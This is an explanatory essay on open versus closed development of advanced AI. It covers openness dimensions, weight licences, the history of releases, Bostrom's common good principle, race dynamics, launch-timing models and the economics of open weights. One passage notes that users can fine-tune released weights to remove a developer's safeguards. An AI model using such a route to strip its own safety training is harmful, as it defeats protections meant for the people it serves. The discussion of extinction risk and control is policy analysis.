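# Open and closed development of advanced AI, and the principle that it should serve the common good

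## What open and closed mean in AI development, and how practice has changed

Open AI development means publishing scientific results, code, training data, finished models, safety methods and plans. Closed development means keeping the science, code and models private, so that outsiders can use a model only through a service its developer controls. Many arrangements fall in between, and most AI companies use more than one. The choice matters more as AI systems become more capable. Several leading companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Some aim to go further and build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

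People often confuse openness with the separate question of whom advanced AI ought to benefit. A company could keep its technology secret and give its profits to the world, or give its models away because that helps it sell something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), wants advanced AI to serve the common good but warns that some kinds of openness could make its arrival more dangerous. Whether it makes sense to hold both views depends a lot on what exactly a developer would publish.

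### What there is to publish

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude begins with research ideas, such as how to arrange the layers of a neural network or how to train it without wasting computing time. Engineers turn the ideas into code that cleans the data, spreads the training over thousands of chips and tests the result. The data is mostly text, images and software gathered from the web, plus worked examples that people or other models have written.

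The next step, training, is the expensive one. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real word, and adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It does this over trillions of words. A second round of training, on instructions, human ratings and problems with checkable answers, turns the text predictor into an assistant. The final values of the internal numbers are called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the training code or data.

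Publishing an idea spares rivals the work of discovering it, but they must still do the engineering and pay for the computing. Publishing the training code removes much of the engineering. Publishing the data would let outsiders check what a model learned from and, together with the code, rebuild it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy, licensing and consent among the obstacles to releasing all of the data. Computing power cannot be published. Bostrom calls software and knowledge of algorithms non-rival goods, which any number of people can use at once, whereas a processor that is busy with one job is unavailable for another. A developer can only disclose how much computing it used, or lend some out.

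Weights hold the results of all that spending in a file that anyone can copy. Users who have the file can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own examples to change how it behaves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can remove the developer's safeguards this way, and that the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Bostrom's dimensions

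Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Under goals, he also considers a project's plans and governance. A lab can be open about one of these and closed about another. It can announce what its newest system can do without explaining how it built the system, or publish a technique for detecting a model's misbehavior without releasing the model. Openness is therefore, in his words, "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions", and each dimension is a matter of degree.

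In his examples of extreme openness, a lab could install always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on research conversations and management meetings, or hire out its staff as consultants to other groups. Even the most open labs of the time did nothing like this. No lab is perfectly closed either, because researchers and interns take ideas with them when they change jobs. Publishing an invention also doesn't mean giving up ownership of it, since an inventor has to publish in order to get a patent.

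Applying Bostrom's 2017 paper to current disputes requires care with the word "openness." When he uses it without a qualifier, he means the prompt release of source code and free publication about algorithms and scientific insights. His main warnings concern this kind of openness, and he views openness about safety and goals favorably. He does not include model weights, which are what most people now argue about. He reasoned that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. Someone who downloads finished weights also avoids the cost of training and needs chips only to run the model. But they don't learn from the download how to build the next model, as they might from the science and code.

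### Open weights and open source

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" has stricter requirements, at least by the definition most people in the field refer to. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, published a version for AI in 2024. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

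Weights alone provide only part of this. As the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains, an open-source system also comes with its training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it. Smith and colleagues report that some people consider this definition too lenient because it accepts an account in place of the data. These critics regard the data as the true equivalent of source code, since the weights are a statistical digest of it.

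Researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and tracked how the model memorised or forgot it at successive points in training. They needed the whole dataset and the saved intermediate versions of the model, and Ai2 had published both. Nobody outside its developer could do this with a model released only as weights.

Most models called "open" would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the account of the data the definition asks for. Everyday usage has shifted accordingly. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that in AI "open source" mainly refers to open weights. Critics use the term "open-washing" for companies that take credit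 for openness while withholding what outsiders would need for real scrutiny.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build Olmo, divides model licences in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) into permissive ones, which allow nearly any use, including resale, and custom ones, which attach conditions. Under the licences of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once it passes a threshold of $20 million. Other licences require users to display the model's name, or forbid certain uses. Courts have hardly tested any of these terms, and prohibitions are hard to enforce against someone who already has the model file. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs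 Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence the Initiative approves, but adds that even such a licence doesn't make a model open-source AI.

Access through a company's service falls between secrecy and publication. Anyone with an account can put questions to Claude or GPT, so outsiders can learn a good deal about the model's strengths and weaknesses. But the weights stay on the company's machines, and the company can log requests, refuse some of them, change the model overnight or cut a customer off. Outsiders can still reproduce much of the model's ability cheaply by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The table adapts Lambert's spectrum of openness, adding a row at the closed end.

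| What the developer does | What outsiders can do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the model for internal use | Nothing, unless the company describes it | Unreleased models at the large labs |
| Sells access as a service | Use it on the company's terms | Claude, GPT |
| Releases weights under a custom licence | Run and alter it, with conditions | Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open |
| Releases weights under a permissive licence | Run, alter and resell it | DeepSeek, Qwen, gpt-oss |
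| Releases weights and much of the data | Study part of how it came about | Nvidia's Nemotron |
| Releases weights, code and data | Study it fully and rebuild it | Olmo, Pythia, SmolLM |

### From open labs to closed services, and partly back

Around 2015 the leading AI companies published freely. Bostrom describes researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online, sometimes with the source code, while their employers gave away software platforms that others could build on. He calls this a high but not maximal degree of openness. The companies were acting partly in their own interest, because good researchers wanted to make a name among their peers and a company that forbade them to publish would have had trouble hiring them. In December 2015 a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI, then a non-profit,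 with openness in its name.

OpenAI itself took the first well-known step back from openness. In February 2019 it described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write passable paragraphs on most subjects, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It chose a staged release, publishing the weights of a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

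OpenAI published a long paper on how it had built GPT-3 in 2020, but customers could use the model only through a paid service. The company said that the income would fund its research and that it could act against misuse of a service in ways it could not once people had downloaded the model. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, also left out the model's size, design, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI thus became closed in stages over about four years, rather than all at once. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has offered its Claude models only as a service.

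Meta, Facebook's parent company, took a more open approach. In May 2022 it shared a large language model called OPT, along with its engineers' training logbook. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and within weeks someone leaked the weights publicly. Llama 2 followed that July and was free for most commercial use. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls it the first open model to approach the frontier, meaning the highest capability of the day. A year later Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights.

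The next push toward open release came from China. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, at about the time OpenAI released a comparable closed model. DeepSeek also described its training methods, but not its data. The Model Openness Framework, an independent grading scheme, therefore put R1 in Class III, the lowest of its three classes. After R1, Lambert's timeline of key releases is mostly Chinese: Qwen3 from Alibaba in April 2025, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI and GLM-4.5 from Zhipu in July, then further GLM and Kimi models through the summer of 2026. The main American entry is gpt-oss, released in August 2025, which was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

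Kimi K3 gives some idea of why a company would do this. Three days after unveiling it in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had used up its computing capacity. It still went ahead with plans to release the weights. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) argues that the release made practical sense because other firms could then run K3 on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone.

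Meta, meanwhile, moved from open towards proprietary models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users, and critics alleged that its training data contained benchmark answers. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Meta then reorganised its AI labs, paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale AI's co-founder its chief AI officer. In April 2026 Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, as a proprietary product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break with Llama, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow.

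Meta did later release open weights, with conditions. In August, it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). The larger release, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can run on high-end Apple desktop computers. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, noted that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training before release.

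### Where things stood in late 2026

The strongest models on the market are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares releases using an index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December 2026, with a score of 368. OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models, the other main contenders, are also available only as services. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level the best closed models had passed about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, at 323, whose weights had been public for two days. Meta's Muse Spark Open had previously held that position for less than seven weeks. Other capable open-weight models include GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese.

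Some companies release both open and closed models. Google keeps Gemini closed but gives away a smaller family, Gemma, whose latest version has a permissive licence. OpenAI offers gpt-oss alongside its closed GPT models. The open models are weaker but still widely used. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many different models, were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The count excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it reflects the habits of price-conscious programmers more than AI use as a whole.

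The closed companies still publish a fair amount. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually release a "system card" or "model card" with each major new model, which reports tests of what the model can do and how it misbehaves. All three publish research on safety and on interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also published long documents on how they want their models to act. In terms of Bostrom's list, the companies are quite open about safety methods and goals, but share very little about data or the code and science behind the newest models. They are less consistently open about capabilities. Outsiders can test any model on sale, but the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka notes of his own comparison.

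## Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the common good

Bostrom proposed the common good principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how the world might prepare for AI far more capable than people. It holds that people should build superintelligence only to benefit "all of humanity" and serve "widely shared ethical ideals". *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 reading-group guide to that part of the book, summarises the reasoning that leads to the principle. If several projects are close to building the first superintelligence, and the winner stands to gain enormously, each has a reason to skimp on safety. Bostrom calls this a race dynamic. Collaboration would reduce it and is best begun early, but in 2014 few powerful people thought the matter important, so Bostrom suggested starting with a statement of the technology's purpose.

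A developer could follow the principle without publishing any code or weights. In the same part of the book, Bostrom considers an international project to build superintelligence and thinks it might need nearly infeasible security, with the work almost completely isolated from the outside world. His 2017 paper on openness lists endorsing such a principle alongside cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures and pledges to collaborate. These are all ways to let rivals gain from each other's success without releasing technology to the public. A company could also keep its models private and share the money, through a windfall clause (an advance promise to donate part of any extremely large profits) or by selling its shares worldwide, as in Bostrom's later model of open global investment.

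### From the 2003 essay to the 2020 chapter

Bostrom set out an earlier version of this idea in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he discussed the goals that programmers ought to give a superintelligence. He wanted its top goal to be friendliness towards all humans and probably many other sentient creatures. He warned that its makers might instead build it to serve only themselves, or whoever had commissioned it. He thought the exact division of the benefits mattered less, because if they were vast enough, even a tiny share would give a person a very long and very good life. By the time of the book, in 2014, he had made the idea a norm for the people building superintelligence rather than a specification for the machine.

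Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn developed the idea in much more detail in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), which appeared as a book chapter in 2020. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities were to begin with, and don't defend any particular political theory. For example, someone who cares little about redistribution today might care more about it once it costs a tiny fraction of national income and transforms the lives of the poor. They call this a "vector field" approach, because it gives a direction of change from each starting point. They use it to derive twelve desiderata, or desirable features of policy, in four groups.

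| Group | Desiderata | Why superintelligence makes them more pressing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Fast progress towards safe superintelligence and its benefits; working safety techniques; drastic stabilising measures if the world would otherwise fail catastrophically to coordinate; little chaos | Both the possible gains and the risk of extinction are unusually large |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; support for good causes that cost almost nothing; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power | The wealth could be enormous, and one group could end up with all of it |
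| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings | People could copy digital minds cheaply and in vast numbers |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; rules that can adapt | Events could be unfamiliar and move very quickly |

The common good principle corresponds mainly to the allocation group. The efficiency group shows that the paper does not assume open technology. The stabilising measures it envisages might include intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge, or a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level). A footnote adds that AI researchers may have to consider what others will do with their findings, whereas in most basic research openness is one of the highest standards.

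### The argument for sharing

The argument begins with the risk that a badly built superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who had no say in its creation. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the danger, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate part of the benefits if things go well. Normally a company that injures people can compensate them afterwards, but here the victims would be dead. Bostrom and colleagues propose more generally that policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks others impose on them, especially where compensation after the harm is impossible. They also warn against applying this rule too strictly, because many useful experiments would never happen if innovators had to pay for every risk they created and got no credit for the benefits they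 spread.

Sharing could also cost the winner very little. Bostrom and his coauthors imagine a world economy so large that 5 percent of its output would give every person $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and other services. With the population of 2018, output would have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which is roughly six doublings. That would take a very long time at historical rates, but the economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. In a more extreme scenario, one very rich state could give everybody on Earth an excellent quality of life for 0.1 percent of its GDP.

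At that level of wealth, whether the rich state gives anything matters far more than whether it gives 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore want policy to minimise the chance that it gives nothing, rather than maximise the average amount it gives. They call this epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It applies to any aim that people would support if it were cheap enough. For example, a planner who cares only slightly about animals may allow factory farming in a poor society but abolish it in a very rich one.

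All this assumes that extra resources eventually become worth little to their owner. But *Superintelligence 28* says that people might keep wanting more resources for much longer if future technology let them buy more time, and not just more entertainment than they have time for.

People should find it easiest to agree to share while nobody knows who will win. The paper compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before learning their own place in it. Most people would rather have a secure income than a small chance of an enormous one, so they have reason to insure each other before they know the result. The paper suggests that much the same is true of power. Most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none.

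Bostrom's remaining argument is that developers who expect to benefit fully even if somebody else gets there first have less motive to put speed ahead of safety, and should find it easier to cooperate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has a 50 percent chance of winning, and could raise it to 60 percent by skipping a safety test, but skipping the test would create a 5 percent chance of destroying everything. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, skipping the test has an expected value of 57 and running it only 50. Now suppose a sharing agreement makes winning worth 95 and losing worth 90. Running the test is then worth 92.5 and skipping it about 88, so the company does better by running it. But a company that doubts its rivals' promises to share will calculate as if there were no agreement.

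### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom assesses the long-term effects of openness by how they bear on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions empowered by such AI use it in ways that promote the common good.

In his 2003 essay, Bostrom describes two ways to end up without a philanthropic superintelligence. Its creators could deliberately build it to serve a select group. Or a well-meaning team could make a mistake in designing its goals and produce, in Bostrom's example, a machine that turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Avoiding both outcomes takes good intentions as well as technical skill, because skill alone would only help creators who want to serve a select group.

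The common good principle addresses the political problem, at least by describing what success would look like. It helps with the control problem only indirectly, by weakening the motive to race, and provides no method for making an AI do what its designers want. Bostrom can therefore support the principle and still oppose a release that would spread the benefits. If the release also made the race closer, it might help with the political problem but make it less likely that anyone would have time to solve the control problem.

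### The Asilomar principles

The idea soon found support outside Bostrom's work. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. The last, "Common Good", closely follows Bostrom's wording and adds that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The fourteenth, "Shared Benefit", covers AI in general, which "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". Another is to foster cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers, but none of the 23 is a commitment to release code.

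Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher who studies moral judgment, said in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he thought the common good principle was fairly straightforward. He cared more about establishing the expectation before anyone had a strong selfish interest in flouting it. Some particular person, company or country would get the technology first, and stating the principle was a way to tell that party in advance, "It's not yours." He also noted that the Asilomar principles were not legally binding.

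Others had doubts about the wording. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (2018), John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, worried that people would take "benefit" to mean whatever each person could afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that the principle looked consequentialist, meaning that it judged actions by their total results, and that such reasoning could justify severely harming a few people to help many others. Lin's objection has some force against a rule about "as many people as possible", but much less against Bostrom's version, which says "all" and whose argument from risk gives each person exposed to the risk a claim that other people's gains do not cancel.

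### Whether a winner would share, and other objections

The most obvious objection is that the winner will break the promise. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everyone would favour the principle until some party gained an advantage, and that this party would then be unlikely to share, particularly with its enemies. The commenter saw hope only in a collaboration that started so early and was so intertwined that nobody could gain dominance by cheating. Greene partly concedes the point, saying that people may feel differently once they have the power.

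Bostrom's best reply is that the winner would give up so little by sharing. This is more convincing for money than for power. A winning country could lift the rest of the world out of poverty with a thousandth of its income and remain as dominant as before, but it could not share control over its rivals without giving some of it up. Most people may be unwilling to gamble for power over others, but the people who lead a race to superintelligence could easily be less typical. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted by the Future of Life Institute, adds that advanced AI might help dictators hold on to power, and that much longer lives would remove one of the main ways power changes hands.

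Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to secure at least minimal generosity. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or the world could make sure that any single dominant actor was generous. People who want to spread AI widely mostly rely on the first, and people who would entrust it to one careful project need the second. A declaration of principle guarantees neither, so the objection seems right about the principle on its own. It is also a reason to want binding commitments while the outcome is still uncertain. Company pledges are one attempt to make such commitments.

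"Widely shared ethical ideals" is also vague. Greene defends some vagueness, because principles have to be general enough for people to agree on and still specific enough to mean something. The phrase rules out a superintelligence that serves one family or ruling party. It also gives reasonable guidance about health and income, for example, where the main objection to helping everyone is the expense. It gives very little guidance where people's ideals conflict directly, as they do over religion or reproduction, and extra wealth doesn't resolve those conflicts. In 2003 Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence to estimate what people would conclude if they were better informed and had thought for much longer. This could help, but people would first have to solve the control problem and decide whose conclusions to ask about.

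Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed with much of the chapter but questioned its underlying assumptions in comments that the 2015 guide reproduces. He wrote that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being easy to improve once it reaches a certain level. If progress is slow and incremental, a highly secretive international project makes less sense. He also thought the simple race model probably didn't fit reality very well, because safety and capability need not trade off against each other. Customers might reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful at all. Finally, he found "AI" too coarse a category, since the case for collaboration depends on what people are building.

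Another participant replied that Bostrom was right to concentrate on the bad cases, because extra effort changes little where incentives already favour safety. That is a sensible way to choose research topics, but it does not show that the bad cases are likely. Brundage's doubts also weaken the case for the secret project more than they weaken the principle, since the girl in Azerbaijan has the same claim whether superintelligence takes a weekend or twenty years. Gradual progress does weaken the argument from ignorance, because the likely winners can be identified while they still have time to change their minds. By 2026 that had partly happened. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) found it unclear who was ahead and put any lead at a few months. The leading companies still had reason to insure against losing to each other, but most countries could already tell that they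 would not produce the winner.

### Whose good counts

"All of humanity" is ambiguous too. It leaves out animals and any digital minds that can suffer, although Bostrom has included both at various times. Bostrom (2024) suggests in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial beings may be "objectionable and unwise". For policy, however, the most important ambiguity is whether the phrase includes future generations. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, only people who already exist count, while on an impersonal view future generations count equally, including people who will be born only if humanity survives.

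In a 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

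That calculation compares launching now with never launching. The next model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Each year of delay makes the launch safer, but some people die who would have benefited from an earlier launch. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk of universal death has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the best time to launch is when the risk is down to about 19 percent. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, or a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

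Further versions add more realistic preferences. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer, and those who care less about the distant future often should too. Giving extra weight to the worse off generally shortens the wait, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

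The answer looks very different if future generations count equally, because extinction would prevent all the lives that might have followed, and a delay of decades would be small by comparison. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

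*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't settle which view is right, and Bostrom writes that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. In a note on the forum version, he explains that he had planned to cover the impersonal view as well, but left it for future work that "might never get done". A reply to a critic in the comments, evidently his, says that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some say.

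Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, was not satisfied with this. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which half of his analysis to publish first. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, because he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. This objection also exposes a gap in the common good principle. Under the argument from risk, the girl in Azerbaijan is compensated for a danger that other people have chosen for her, but she has no vote on whether to accept it.

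Whether openness is desirable also depends on whether one prioritises present or future people. Faster progress is an advantage if the people now alive are the ones who count, and Bostrom thought in 2017 that openness would probably speed AI up, though only modestly. He adds in a footnote that openness would make the race closer, which would make it more likely that the benefits spread widely. For someone alive today, getting some reasonable fraction of a future civilisation's resources matters far more than the fraction's size, so a closer race might be worth its extra danger. On the impersonal view he reaches the opposite conclusion, because a closer race leaves less room for caution and makes a singleton less likely. Two people could therefore both accept the common good principle and disagree about whether to publish the science and code.

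## The case for open development

Many people who favour open development see publishing models as the most direct way to make AI serve everyone. A company may break a promise to share future profits, but people can keep using a model they have downloaded whatever its developer later decides. Most of their arguments are more practical, though, and concern prices, competition and the quality of safety research.

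### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent recent statement of the case is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), traced the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. Some officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and the signatories wanted to prevent restrictions on open weights in general. They also asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

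The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now underlies most of the internet. They argue that open weights let a hospital or a startup build on an advanced model without training its own or paying top prices for every small task. Competition then spreads to chips, cloud services and applications, and customers keep control of their data and of whatever they have taught the model. The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need it too, and that relying on a few closed providers creates "single points of failure".

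Twenty-five organisations signed the first version of the open letter, which Nvidia posted, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X.

Most of the signatories have something to gain from cheap, plentiful models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish model weights. Perplexity, Box and Replit build products on top of models, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own stakes in hundreds of startups that have to buy AI. Google and OpenAI, which signed later, make most of their AI money from closed models but also give away smaller ones. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but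 they may help explain why the letter is about weights and barely covers training data or code, which most of these companies keep private.

Anthropic, the best-known company that did not sign, sells only closed models and so has a commercial interest in opposing open development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless accepted much of the economic case. In Anthropic's response, he said he had never wanted a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

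Non-profit groups, which have less at stake commercially, make similar arguments. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorsed a university-led call for more American open models, on the grounds that they promote competition through local control and lower costs. Giandana Gigena's *Openness in AI development* (2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence and a way to give people more agency over AI. That is closer to Bostrom's "all of humanity" than the July letter, which is mostly about what open weights would do for the United States.

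### Copying, prices and dependence on a supplier

The economic argument starts from the fact that a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, so the only real expense is the computing needed to run it.

Suppose that running a model costs 25 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and that its only seller charges $2. A small charity would pay up to $1 per million tokens to translate some documents, so it goes without, even though serving it would cost only 25 cents. If the model's weights are free, any firm with suitable chips can offer the same model, and a host that charges $2 will lose its customers to one that charges 30 cents. The charity gets its translations, and existing customers pay less. Economists call this a gain in static efficiency, which means better use of something that already exists.

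Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. Users of a closed service have to accept it when the company raises the price or retires a model. Anyone with the weights can move to another host, or run the model on their own machines and keep the same version for years. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a search-and-rescue drone cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre. Local use also suits hospitals that are not allowed to send patient records elsewhere, and people who speak languages that commercial developers neglect.

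This independence has limits. People who had built on Llama could keep their copies when Meta turned to proprietary models, but they couldn't make Meta release a successor. The largest models also need expensive hardware and skilled staff. Bostrom noted in 2017 that free software might help technically sophisticated users more than people who are both poor and unskilled, though these people could still benefit from products others build with it.

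### Adoption and prices in 2025 and 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from the routing service OpenRouter. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) estimated how OpenRouter's traffic changed after DeepSeek published R1, and separated out the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillion tokens) | The four labs' share |
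| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Nearly all of the change in shares came in the first half of 2026. Use of the closed models grew almost fortyfold over the whole period, so open models seem to have expanded the market more than they took customers from closed ones. Taboga calls his account descriptive, and these figures can't show how much people would have used AI if DeepSeek had not released R1.

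R1 gave advocates of open development a strong example on price. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. Kimi K3 was a weaker example. At launch, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5, but K3 used a lot of tokens to reach an answer. Running a standard set of tests cost about $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and $640 with xAI's Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker closed model. The K3 figures reflect Moonshot's own launch prices, before the weights were released and other hosts could compete, but openness doesn't make an enormous model cheap to run.

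Open models do best where price matters and the work is not too hard. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models on a test of graduate-level science questions. Open models gave the best results at low and middling prices, while closed models made the fewest errors overall. On some tasks, closed models no longer have that lead. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Open-weight models scored highest, but the best closed models were too close behind to establish which were better. When the models could exchange up to 300 messages on a task, GLM-5.3-flash scored highest, at $2 a run.

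Many customers pay for closed models even when a cheaper open one looks just as good. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025 and took over 95 percent of the revenue, although open models were about 84 percent cheaper and typically caught up on benchmarks within three to six months. They then calculated how much users would have saved by switching whenever an available open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed one they had used. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings came to about $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions.

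That figure is easy to misread. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, so the scaling does a lot of the work. Nagle and Yue also can't tell whether customers were making a mistake or paying for something that benchmarks leave out, such as reliability, a supplier they can sue, or not having to rebuild their systems. They describe their estimate as the value customers implicitly place on such things. If the customers are right, much of the $24.8 billion isn't waste. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out what people gain by adapting open models or learning from them, which could be worth more than the direct savings. (Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter.)

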